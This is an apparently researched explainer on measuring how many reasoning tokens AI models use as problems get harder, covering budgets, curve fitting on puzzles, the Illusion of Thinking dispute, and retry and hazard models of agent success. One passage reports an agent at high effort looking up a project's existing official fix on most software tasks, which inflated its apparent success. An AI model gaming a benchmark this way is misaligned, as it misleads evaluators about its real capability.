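To measure native effort, a researcher runs each problem several times, commonly five, at the model's default settings, with a token limit high enough that it rarely cuts off an answer. The researcher then plots the median effort of the successful runs on each problem against difficulty, alongside the success rate.

The default effort setting needs to be recorded because it differs between models. Moon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use medium effort when a customer leaves the setting blank, while Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Claude Fable 5.

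Several runs per problem are necessary because a model can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on a set of AIME problems, six times per model on each problem. The longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and up to 9.7 times as many.

The median keeps a few very long runs from dominating the result. In Moon's test, Fable 5's median cost was $0.10 and its mean was $0.22, because one of the 30 calls cost $1.99, almost a third of the total. Anyone setting a budget still needs the mean, since they have to pay for the long runs too.

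### Measuring required effort

To measure required effort, the researcher varies the budget:

1. Choose a group of problems of similar difficulty.
2. Set a series of token budgets, each double the last.
3. Run every problem at every budget and record the success rate.
4. Find the budget at which success crosses 50%, interpolating on a logarithmic scale.
5. Repeat for harder groups, and plot the crossing points against difficulty.

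The table below gives invented success rates for two models on the same problems. When token use isn't constrained, the wordy model typically uses 12,000 tokens and the terse one 3,000.

| Token budget | Wordy model | Terse model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 25% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 35% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 60% |
| 8,000 | 78% | 65% |
| 16,000 | 80% | 66% |

The wordy model crosses 50% a third of the way from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens on the logarithmic scale, so its required effort is 1,000 × 2^(1/3), or about 1,260 tokens. The terse model needs about 3,030. The wordy model has four times the terse model's native effort but less than half its required effort. It usually finds the answer early and then spends thousands of tokens checking it.

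The crossing point is only as precise as the success rates. With 100 problems and one run each, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The wordy model gains 15 points between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, so an error of five points would change the estimate of its required effort by about 26%.

How the researcher enforces the budget also matters. Ma and colleagues used budget forcing, in which software ends the reasoning when the model reaches its limit and makes it give a final answer. At a budget of 700 tokens on a set of competition problems, the model scored 28.9% with its usual reasoning and 51.3% when it skipped the reasoning and went straight to a solution. By the 50% standard, 700 tokens were therefore enough only when the model skipped the reasoning. The effort settings that companies offer are a poor substitute for a budget, because a level such as "high"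 does not specify a number of tokens. The settings acted as ceilings in Hu and Wang's arithmetic tests, but Sun and colleagues found that they behave more like a multiplier, increasing token use even on tasks that a model solves at every setting.

More tokens do not always help. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at a certain reasoning length, which varies by task and model. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, the best limit was 1,000 tokens for one model and 2,000 for a larger one. The success rate can therefore rise past 50% and then fall back below it as the token budget grows. Required effort is the budget at which it first reaches 50%. If a model never reaches 50%, the researcher should record its required effort as above the largest budget tested. Leaving those problems out would understate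 the effort that hard problems require.

If an agent does not know its token budget, one run at the largest budget is enough to show whether it would have succeeded at each smaller one. For example, an agent that succeeds after three million tokens would have failed with a budget of two million and succeeded with four million.

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, estimated the minimum answer length for each question. They gave several models 31 different instructions, such as "be concise" or a word limit, and looked for the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On a set of math problems, GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens when told to think step by step. They calculate that an average of 172 would have been enough if the model had used only the minimum for each question.

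These thresholds correctly sorted about 90% or more of the answers. But that figure includes questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which any method would sort perfectly. Lee and colleagues also chose each threshold after seeing the results.

### What token-efficiency studies have found

Native effort varies widely between models that can solve the same problems. Nous Research found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions such as what the capital of Australia is. On one algebra problem, DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Nous Research used only a few questions of each kind. It also set effort to "high", so the results do not show the models' default behavior.

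Wani and colleagues analyzed 151 sets of results on seven standard tests and found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost. They also measured the effect of higher effort settings. The last column of the table below is each accuracy change divided by the efficiency score they report for it.

| Model and change of setting | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens used, relative to the lower setting |
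|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | AIME 2025 (math) | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | GPQA Diamond (science) | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond (science) | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
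| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. The AIME has 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem.

Switching reasoning on can make a much larger difference than raising the token budget. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), switching it on raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and its average token use from 1,943 to 8,728. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that reasoning added 12.7 points to GPT-5.4's score on multiple-choice questions, but that raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added at most 2.1 points for any of four model families.

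These results fit the idea of required effort. Once most of a test's problems are past their crossing points, a larger budget can help only with the few that remain. The small returns may not hold for long tasks, such as the simulated network attack that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Higher effort settings can also change what an agent does with its tokens. On real software problems, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning had come from finding the existing fix.

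### Computation per token

Chen, Peng and colleagues tried to measure how much thinking goes into each token. A language model processes a token through a stack of layers, and after each layer researchers can read off which next token it would predict. Chen, Peng and colleagues call a token a "deep-thinking token" if the prediction comes close to its final form only in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The prediction tends to settle later for the number after an equals sign than for words such as "and".

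The researchers then measured how the share of deep-thinking tokens in an answer correlated with accuracy across eight model variants and four tests. The correlation averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens. The negative correlation may partly reflect difficulty, since models write more on problems they are likely to fail. Both correlations also look stronger than they would for individual answers, because the researchers sorted the answers into five groups and compared the groups' averages.

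The share of deep-thinking tokens cannot replace the measures above on the vertical axis. Every token passes through all the layers, so a token that settles late takes no more operations than one that settles early. Measuring the share also requires access to a model's internal states, so outsiders cannot do it for closed models. The share may be more useful for saving effort. Chen, Peng and colleagues started 48 answers to each problem and continued only the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens in their first 50 tokens. This matched or beat the accuracy of a vote among all 48 and used about half the compute.

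## Fitting the curve on puzzles that can be made larger

Researchers can make a puzzle larger step by step without changing its rules, and software can check every answer. Large puzzles are also unlikely to appear in a model's training data. Experiments with such puzzles give the cleanest effort curves, and researchers have argued at length about why some of these curves turn down for the largest puzzles.

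### The Tents experiment

Estermann and Wattenhofer's study of the Tents puzzle is simple enough to replicate and cost about $80 in model fees. In the puzzle, every tree on a grid needs its own tent in a neighboring cell, no two tents may touch, and numbers along the edges give the number of tents in each row and column. The researchers generated puzzles on the "easy" setting, measured size as rows times columns, and gave the same instructions to R1, o3-mini, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They recorded Gemini's response time because its number of thinking tokens was unknown.

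They chose Tents partly because a known program solves it in linear time, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of cells. If a model reasoned in a similar way, its token use should grow the same way. However, the program can run in linear time only on puzzles that suit it. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) lists Tents as NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large grid.

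Estermann and Wattenhofer got the similar slopes for R1 and o3-mini by fitting straight lines to the token counts on solved puzzles. The fit was worse for QwQ, probably because it solved few puzzles of more than about 20 cells. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini could solve grids of up to 10 by 10, but it also used more tokens on small grids that it could already solve at a lower setting.

The researchers also plotted all of o3-mini's attempts, including the failures. Its token use peaked near 100 cells, the largest size any model solved, and then fell. The other models showed no such peak.

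### Straight line, power law or exponential

Estermann and Wattenhofer tested only a straight line and judged its fit by R², the share of the variation in token counts that the line accounts for. A high R² does not rule out other shapes. If effort grows with the square of puzzle size, a straight line fitted to sizes from 1 to 10 still has an R² of 0.95.

With E for effort and D for difficulty, the usual candidates are:

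- straight line: E = c + k·D
- power law: E = a·D^b
- exponential: E = A·g^D

Here g is the factor by which effort grows with each added unit of difficulty. A power law plots as a straight line on log-log axes, while an exponential does so when only the effort axis is logarithmic.

A better test than R² is to fit each curve to the smaller puzzles and see which one predicts the larger ones. Berdoz and colleagues' results allow a small version of this test. They gave four models 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles per level. On Tents, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3,165 tokens on 16 cells and 7,403 on 36 cells. The table below extends each curve from those two points.

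| Curve | Prediction for 64 cells | Prediction for 225 cells |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line | 13,300 | 47,000 |
| Power law with an exponent of 1.05 | 13,500 | 50,000 |
| Exponential, doubling every 16 cells | 24,300 | 23 million |

GPT-5 averaged 13,975 tokens on 64 cells and solved all five puzzles. The straight line and the power law both predicted this average to within 5%, while the exponential's prediction was 74% too high. The straight line and the power law cannot be distinguished with these data, because they are nearly the same curve when the exponent is close to 1. Even at 225 cells their predictions differ by only about 6%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

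If the researcher had fitted all three sizes at once, the exponential would have seemed to fit much better. Its largest error would have been 14%, which is easy to attribute to chance with only five puzzles per size. But it would still have predicted about two million tokens for 225 cells, some 40 times what the straight line predicted.

The other three models also used tokens roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Between 16 and 64 cells, the exponent was 0.86 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, 1.16 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 1.18 for DeepSeek V3.2. Estermann and Wattenhofer's result held for these stronger models, though the evidence covers only three puzzle sizes.

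Token counts usually vary by a similar percentage at every puzzle size, so their absolute scatter is much larger on large puzzles. A line fitted to raw token counts therefore mostly reflects those puzzles. Fitting the logarithm of the token count weights the sizes more equally. An R² calculated on tokens is not comparable with one calculated on their logarithms, because the two measure errors on different scales. Researchers should also choose sizes that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 cells.

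### Keeping only the successes

Fitting the curve only to solved puzzles avoids treating the tokens used in a failed attempt as the number needed for a solution. But it biases the slope if the failures are not random.

Suppose half the puzzles of each size are simple and half are tricky. At 50 cells, the simple ones take 5,000 tokens and the tricky ones 15,000. The model solves them all, so the average is 10,000. At 100 cells, the simple ones take 10,000 tokens and the tricky ones would take 30,000, but the model now solves only the simple ones. The average for solved puzzles is still 10,000, so effort appears not to grow with size (an exponent of 0), even though doubling the size of either kind of puzzle doubles the tokens it needs.

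There is some evidence that the longer attempts fail more often. Berdoz and colleagues used a language model to split the reasoning of three models into separate claims, such as "there is a tent in this cell". On Tents grids of the same sizes, ten failed attempts averaged 256 claims, while 35 successful ones averaged 168. If this pattern is common, a curve fitted only to successes is too shallow near its end point.

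The bias reverses when models fail because they stop too soon. The successful attempts are then the longer ones, so the fitted curve may be too steep.

The simplest remedy is to fit the curve only over sizes where the model solves nearly every puzzle, for example at least 90%. A researcher who needs the harder sizes can use required effort instead, which counts failures at each budget. An attempt that reached the token limit shows that a solution by that route would have taken at least that many tokens. Statistical methods for censored data, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has recovered, can include such attempts without treating the limit as the number of tokens needed.

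### Curves that turn down

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple, drew wide attention to curves that turn down. The paper used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** the player moves a stack of disks between pegs.
- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. With N checkers of each color, this takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.
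- **Blocks World:** the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, which does not reason before answering. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the answers move by move.

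On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds failed almost completely. The reasoning models' token use started to fall near the size at which their accuracy approached zero. The fall was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

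On easy puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early and then kept trying wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the solution late, after several wrong attempts. Native effort is therefore well above required effort on easy puzzles, which makes the curve look flatter there than it would if Claude stopped as soon as it had the answer.

Because token use fell while plenty of the budget remained, the researchers concluded that reasoning models had a basic limit. When they gave models a complete procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This was surprising because following a procedure should take less work than finding one.

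### Objections and replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiments had mostly measured limits in their own design. Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing.

One objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Models had to list every move, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens. Thirteen need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen also quotes a model's explanation that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

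The token limit cannot explain most of the failures. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a full answer for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before the end of the list, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks. A model that only cut its answer short would have made correct moves until it stopped. The revised paper also drops results for more than 12 disks.

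Lawsen then asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake, which the original task tested at that size. Asking for a program would also bring the exponent of the effort curve close to 0, because a program for 15 disks is as short as one for five.

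A more serious flaw affected River Crossing. The boat held three people in every puzzle with more than three pairs, which made the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. The original paper counted these cases as failures. The Apple researchers have since restricted the results to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where the shortest solution takes 11 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 2^(2N+1) as the number of ways to place N pairs and the boat on the two banks, so three pairs allow only 128 positions, many of which break the rules.

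In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. To shorten the answers in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem.

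The River Crossing results were very different when the test included only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It used the most tokens and failed most often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It had little difficulty with two-person boats, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the size of the boat also changes.

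### A sudden collapse can come from a steady error rate

Lawsen also notes that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. If one wrong move spoils the answer, accuracy will fall toward zero as the puzzle grows, even if the model is equally reliable on each token at every size.

The fall looks especially sudden in the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with each disk. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of moves, however many disks there are:

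| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Some of the Apple results fit this pattern. R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so a steady error rate per move would square the chance of success, reducing it to about 3%. At that rate, 25 attempts would often produce no successes.

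The revised paper tries to answer this objection by running R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens. The collapse then came at eight disks instead of nine. However, a model that always picks its most likely token can still make wrong moves.

The location of the first mistake is better evidence against a steady error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made a mistake before move 50. If every move carried the same risk, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both puzzles, so its error rate per move seems to have risen with the number of disks. A steady error rate also does not explain why models wrote fewer tokens on larger puzzles.

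The second procedure the Apple researchers gave models, for Checker Jumping, tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. Models did no better with it, but following it still requires a search, so this result is weaker evidence than the first about whether models can carry out a fixed list of steps.

### Why token use falls

An effort curve can level off or fall for several reasons, and an average token count does not distinguish between them. A researcher needs each attempt's token count, answer and reason for stopping.

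| Cause | What the attempts look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran out of tokens | Counts pile up at the limit, and answers are cut off | Raise the limit |
| The model stopped early | Counts are well below the limit, and answers are wrong or incomplete | Make it continue, or split the task into stages |
| The model changed its method | Counts fall, but answers stay correct | Read the reasoning, and fix the form of the answer |
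| A mistake ended the test | Total counts fall because later stages never ran | Count tokens per stage |
| The puzzle became easier | Counts fall, and answers stay correct or improve | Compare with another measure of difficulty |

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that total token use on the Tower of Hanoi fell from eight disks onward, partly because a wrong move in the first few requests ended the attempt. They therefore recommend looking at tokens per request. When they had two copies of Gemini take turns, the pair began to struggle with only four disks, but token use stayed high because they often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

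The newer Tents results show the difference between running out of tokens and stopping early. The table below gives the average token counts Berdoz and colleagues recorded. Every model solved at least four of the five 8 by 8 grids, but none solved any of the 15 by 15 grids. The last column scales up each model's 8 by 8 average in proportion to the number of cells.

| Model | 4 by 4 | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 15 by 15 | 15 by 15 if tokens had stayed proportional |
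|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 3,165 | 7,403 | 13,975 | 22,825 | 49,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,890 | 9,682 | 19,951 | 28,922 | 70,000 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6,486 | 11,592 | 21,452 | 19,693 | 75,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 5,734 | 16,161 | 28,705 | 64,211 | 101,000 |

Kimi K2 almost certainly ran out of tokens. It averaged exactly 65,536 tokens on five other puzzles at the hardest level, which must be the limit, and its average on Tents was just below that. A proportional curve would have required about 101,000 tokens, so these failures do not show whether Kimi K2 could solve the grid with a larger budget.

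GPT-5 stopped early, using less than half the tokens that a proportional curve would require. It could have used more, since it averaged about 40,000 on the hardest level of Keen, a number puzzle. Qwen3 used fewer tokens on 225 cells than on 64. The end points of all four models are between 64 and 225 cells, a range too wide to show whether any of them could have passed 100 cells, where the models of early 2025 stopped.

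Averages over many puzzles can hide these downturns. GPT-5's average across all 21 puzzles rose from 17,274 tokens at the second-hardest level to 19,862 at the hardest, but its average fell on 10 of the 21. On Magnets, for example, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles at the second-hardest level, using an average of 14,494 tokens, and none at the hardest level, using an average of 3,365. Some of the low averages may come from technical faults. Berdoz and colleagues excluded runs of less than about 1,000 tokens for this reason when they compared failed and successful attempts at Tents.

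The downturn is therefore real in some newer models, but it is not universal. It varies with the model, the puzzle and the token limit. The end points in the original dispute are also out of date, because they come from models released in the first half of 2025.

### Whether effort adds up

Most problems cannot be made larger by changing one number, and nobody knows how many steps their shortest solutions take. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test whether effort grows in proportion to difficulty without measuring difficulty directly.

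They start from the idea that an efficient model's token use should be proportional to the number of elementary steps in the shortest correct solution. They call this the compute law. In terms of the effort curve, it says that the exponent is 1. The law has two consequences that researchers can test:

- If one question takes more steps than another, the model should use at least as many tokens on it.
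- If two unrelated questions appear in one prompt, the model should use about as many tokens as it does on the two questions separately.

Together these two rules establish the law, provided there are always enough unrelated questions to combine. Suppose one prompt joins three questions of two steps each, and another joins two questions of three steps each. Both prompts need six steps, so by the first rule they should take the same number of tokens. By the second rule, three times the tokens for a two-step question must then equal twice the tokens for a three-step question. The number of tokens per step is therefore the same for both, and the argument works for any other pair of lengths.

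The first rule alone shows very little about the exponent, since token use can rise at every step whether it grows slowly or explosively.

To test the first rule, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions, ten each in math, science, language and code. Each question had 30 versions, which repeated the same operation between one and 30 times. In one question, the model followed a path through a grid of letters that changed after every move. They ran 11 models eight times on every version and averaged the token counts over the 40 questions. They calculated the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the number of tokens used. This correlation is 1 if token use rises at every step.

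Ten of the models had correlations between 0.967 and 0.995. The exception was the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which had a correlation of 0.875 overall but only 0.151 on code and −0.346 on language. On some code questions it produced no reasoning before answering. Averaging over 40 questions removes much of the random variation, so the correlations for single questions would be weaker.

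For the second rule, the researchers took 250 pairs of problems from a standard math test, each pair drawn from two different subjects. They asked each problem alone and then both in one prompt. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the average tokens on the separate problems and C₁₂ for the average on the combined prompt, they calculated

average of |C₁₂ − (C₁ + C₂)| / average of (C₁ + C₂).

A score of 0 would mean that tokens add up perfectly. The 11 models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, so the token count for a combined prompt typically differed from the expected total by a third to a half. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and changing the wording of the instructions made little difference. The researchers also tested three of the models on common-sense questions, and tokens did not add up there either.

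In most cases, models used too few tokens on the combined prompt. The smallest DeepSeek model used an average of 2,177 tokens on a problem about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and always solved both. When it received the two problems together, it used only 732 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 25%.

Some of the gap is noise, because each average comes from only eight runs. If token counts on the same problem typically vary by 40%, noise alone would produce a score of about 0.14 even if tokens added up perfectly. Two separate answers also include two introductions and two final checks, while a combined answer may need only one of each. But these effects are probably too small to explain scores above 0.3, and noise would not make the combined prompt use fewer tokens than the two separate prompts more often than it uses more.

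The result affects how native effort curves should be interpreted. If a model used a third fewer tokens on every pair than on the two problems separately, doubling the work would raise its token use by only about a third, giving an exponent of about 0.4. The model would have cut its reasoning short and made more mistakes, but a researcher might read the low exponent as growing efficiency on longer tasks.

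Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy on two unrelated problems together equals the product of its accuracies on each. A model that solves one problem 80% of the time and the other 70% of the time should get both right 56% of the time. None of the models followed this rule closely either.

The researchers then trained four small models so that the number of tokens used on a combined prompt would be closer to the total used on its two problems separately. To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model answer each problem and each combined prompt eight times. From the correct answers, they picked one for each problem and one for the combined prompt, choosing the three so that the length of the combined answer was as close as possible to the sum of the other two. The smallest DeepSeek model's score improved from 0.53 to 0.31 (lower is better). Average accuracy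 on six math tests rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points across the four models.

Part of that gain came from copying a stronger model. When the researchers trained on correct answers chosen at random, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Choosing answers whose lengths added up raised it by a further 1.2 to 3.1 points. The models may have made this further gain because they learned to spend more tokens on prompts that contain more work, rather than because of additivity itself. Answers to combined prompts tend to be too short, so the selection probably favored longer ones.

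## Explaining why effort rises in proportion or explodes

When a model makes occasional mistakes, how fast its effort grows with task length depends on how much work it loses each time. Effort explodes on long tasks if every mistake forces the model to start again, but rises in proportion to the task's length if the model catches mistakes soon after making them.

### Starting again after every mistake

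Suppose a task has length D, in hours of human work, and a model has a 50% chance of getting through any stretch of length h without a mistake. It completes the whole task with probability 2^(−D/h). If it has to start again after each failure, it needs 2^(D/h) attempts on average. Each attempt takes effort in proportion to D, so the expected effort is

E = a·D·2^(D/h),

where a is the effort per hour of task length.

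Let h be one hour and a be 100,000 tokens. A one-hour task takes two attempts on average, or 200,000 tokens. An eight-hour task takes 256 attempts on average, or about 205 million tokens, which is 1,024 times as many for a task eight times as long.

This assumes that the model finishes each attempt before it detects that it has failed. If it detects a mistake immediately, the expected effort falls to a·(h/ln 2)·(2^(D/h) − 1), which is about 37 million tokens for the eight-hour task. This is a large reduction, but effort still grows exponentially.

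The log-log slope of the restart formula is 1 + 0.69·D/h. It is close to 1 for tasks much shorter than h, 1.69 for a task of length h, and 6.5 for a task eight times as long as h. A constant error rate therefore produces the curve that Redwood Research expects, in which effort rises roughly in proportion to task length and then explodes.

### Catching mistakes along the way

Now suppose the model checks its work every s hours and redoes only the last stretch if it finds a mistake. Each stretch takes 2^(s/h) attempts on average, and there are D/s stretches, so

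E = a·(D/s)·s·2^(s/h) = a·D·2^(s/h).

D no longer appears in the exponential term, so the effort exponent is 1. The error rate and the time between checks affect only the height of the curve. The table uses the same model as before, with h equal to one hour.

| Task length | Tokens with restarts | Tokens with hourly checks | Tokens with checks every 15 minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 200,000 | 200,000 | 119,000 |
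| 2 hours | 800,000 | 400,000 | 238,000 |
| 4 hours | 6.4 million | 800,000 | 476,000 |
| 8 hours | 205 million | 1.6 million | 951,000 |
| 16 hours | 105 billion | 3.2 million | 1.9 million |

Checks also take effort. If each check takes as many tokens as v hours of work, checking after every s hours of work multiplies the total by 1 + v/s. When a check takes as many tokens as five minutes of work, checking about every 18 minutes uses the fewest tokens, 1.57 times as many as a run without mistakes or checks. Checking every minute would use about six times as many as that run.

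### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which reasoning models had collapsed at around eight disks. The paper used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Each call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, made a single move. The model received a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions.

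The system used voting instead of checks. It requested each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes, and it discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. It solved the whole puzzle without an error.

Voting works because a wrong answer rarely gains a large lead. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all its wrong answers agree. The wrong answer then wins about once in 970,000 steps if the required lead is three votes, and about once in 96 million if it is four. Raising the required lead by one vote therefore allows a task roughly 100 times as long. Total effort grows in proportion to N·ln N, where N is the number of steps, so the effort exponent at a million steps is only about 1.07.

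If each call has to make many steps, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call rather than with the length of the whole task. Meyerson and colleagues show that with m steps per call and accuracy p per step, the cost includes a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy, this factor is 1 for one step, 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because, once the researchers had supplied the strategy, the model needed only a short list of disk positions to work out its next move. The experiment tested whether a model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one.

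### When checks and retries fail

Both formulas assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever went wrong before. In practice, a model may repeat its mistakes. Even on the Tower of Hanoi, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Many of these errors came in long or badly formatted answers. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

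Repeated failures are common on realistic tasks too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This makes retries less useful than an average success rate suggests. If a model has a 25% chance of success on every task, it needs an average of four attempts per task. If it has a 45% chance on half the tasks and 5% on the rest, its average success rate is still 25%, but it needs an average of 11 attempts per task. If it can never solve some of the tasks, retrying won't help on those.

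Checks can also miss mistakes. Suppose the model in the table checks its work every 15 minutes but catches only 90% of faulty stretches. About 1.9% of the stretches it accepts are wrong. After eight hours, or 32 stretches, the chance that all of them are right is only 55%. The checks have lengthened h from one hour to about nine, but the chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If the only remedy is to start again, effort still explodes, but on longer tasks.

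Some problems can't be checked partway through. A flawed design, for example, may look fine until someone tests the finished product. Other tasks can be split only into large pieces, which can still lower the cost. *agent economics a botec on feasibility* (2026) estimates the cost of a 24-hour task for an agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks half the time. The agent needs about 28 attempts, which together cost 4.3 times what a person would charge. Splitting the task into four to eight pieces reduces this to one to two times what a person would charge, including the cost of splitting it.

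### The half-life model

The restart formula assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every hour of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave roughly this way. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, this risk is called the hazard. When the hazard is constant, h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

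If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% time horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The constant-hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but Ord compared them without a formal statistical test.

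A constant hazard fitted people less well. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks, which would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the average may have combined people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has a second adjustable number, κ:

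chance of success = 2^(−(D/h)^κ).

In the Weibull curve, the hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls during the task when κ is below 1. Estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. However, METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve.

The number of retries needed depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table below gives the average number of attempts needed if all tasks of the same length are equally hard. The logistic curve uses METR's average slope of 0.6.

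| Task length, relative to the 50% time horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 11 | 7 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 39 | 12 |

With the logistic curve, effort approaches a power law with an exponent of about 1.87 instead of exploding, even if the agent starts again after every failure. The three columns differ most on tasks far beyond the time horizon, where agents rarely succeed and there is the least data.

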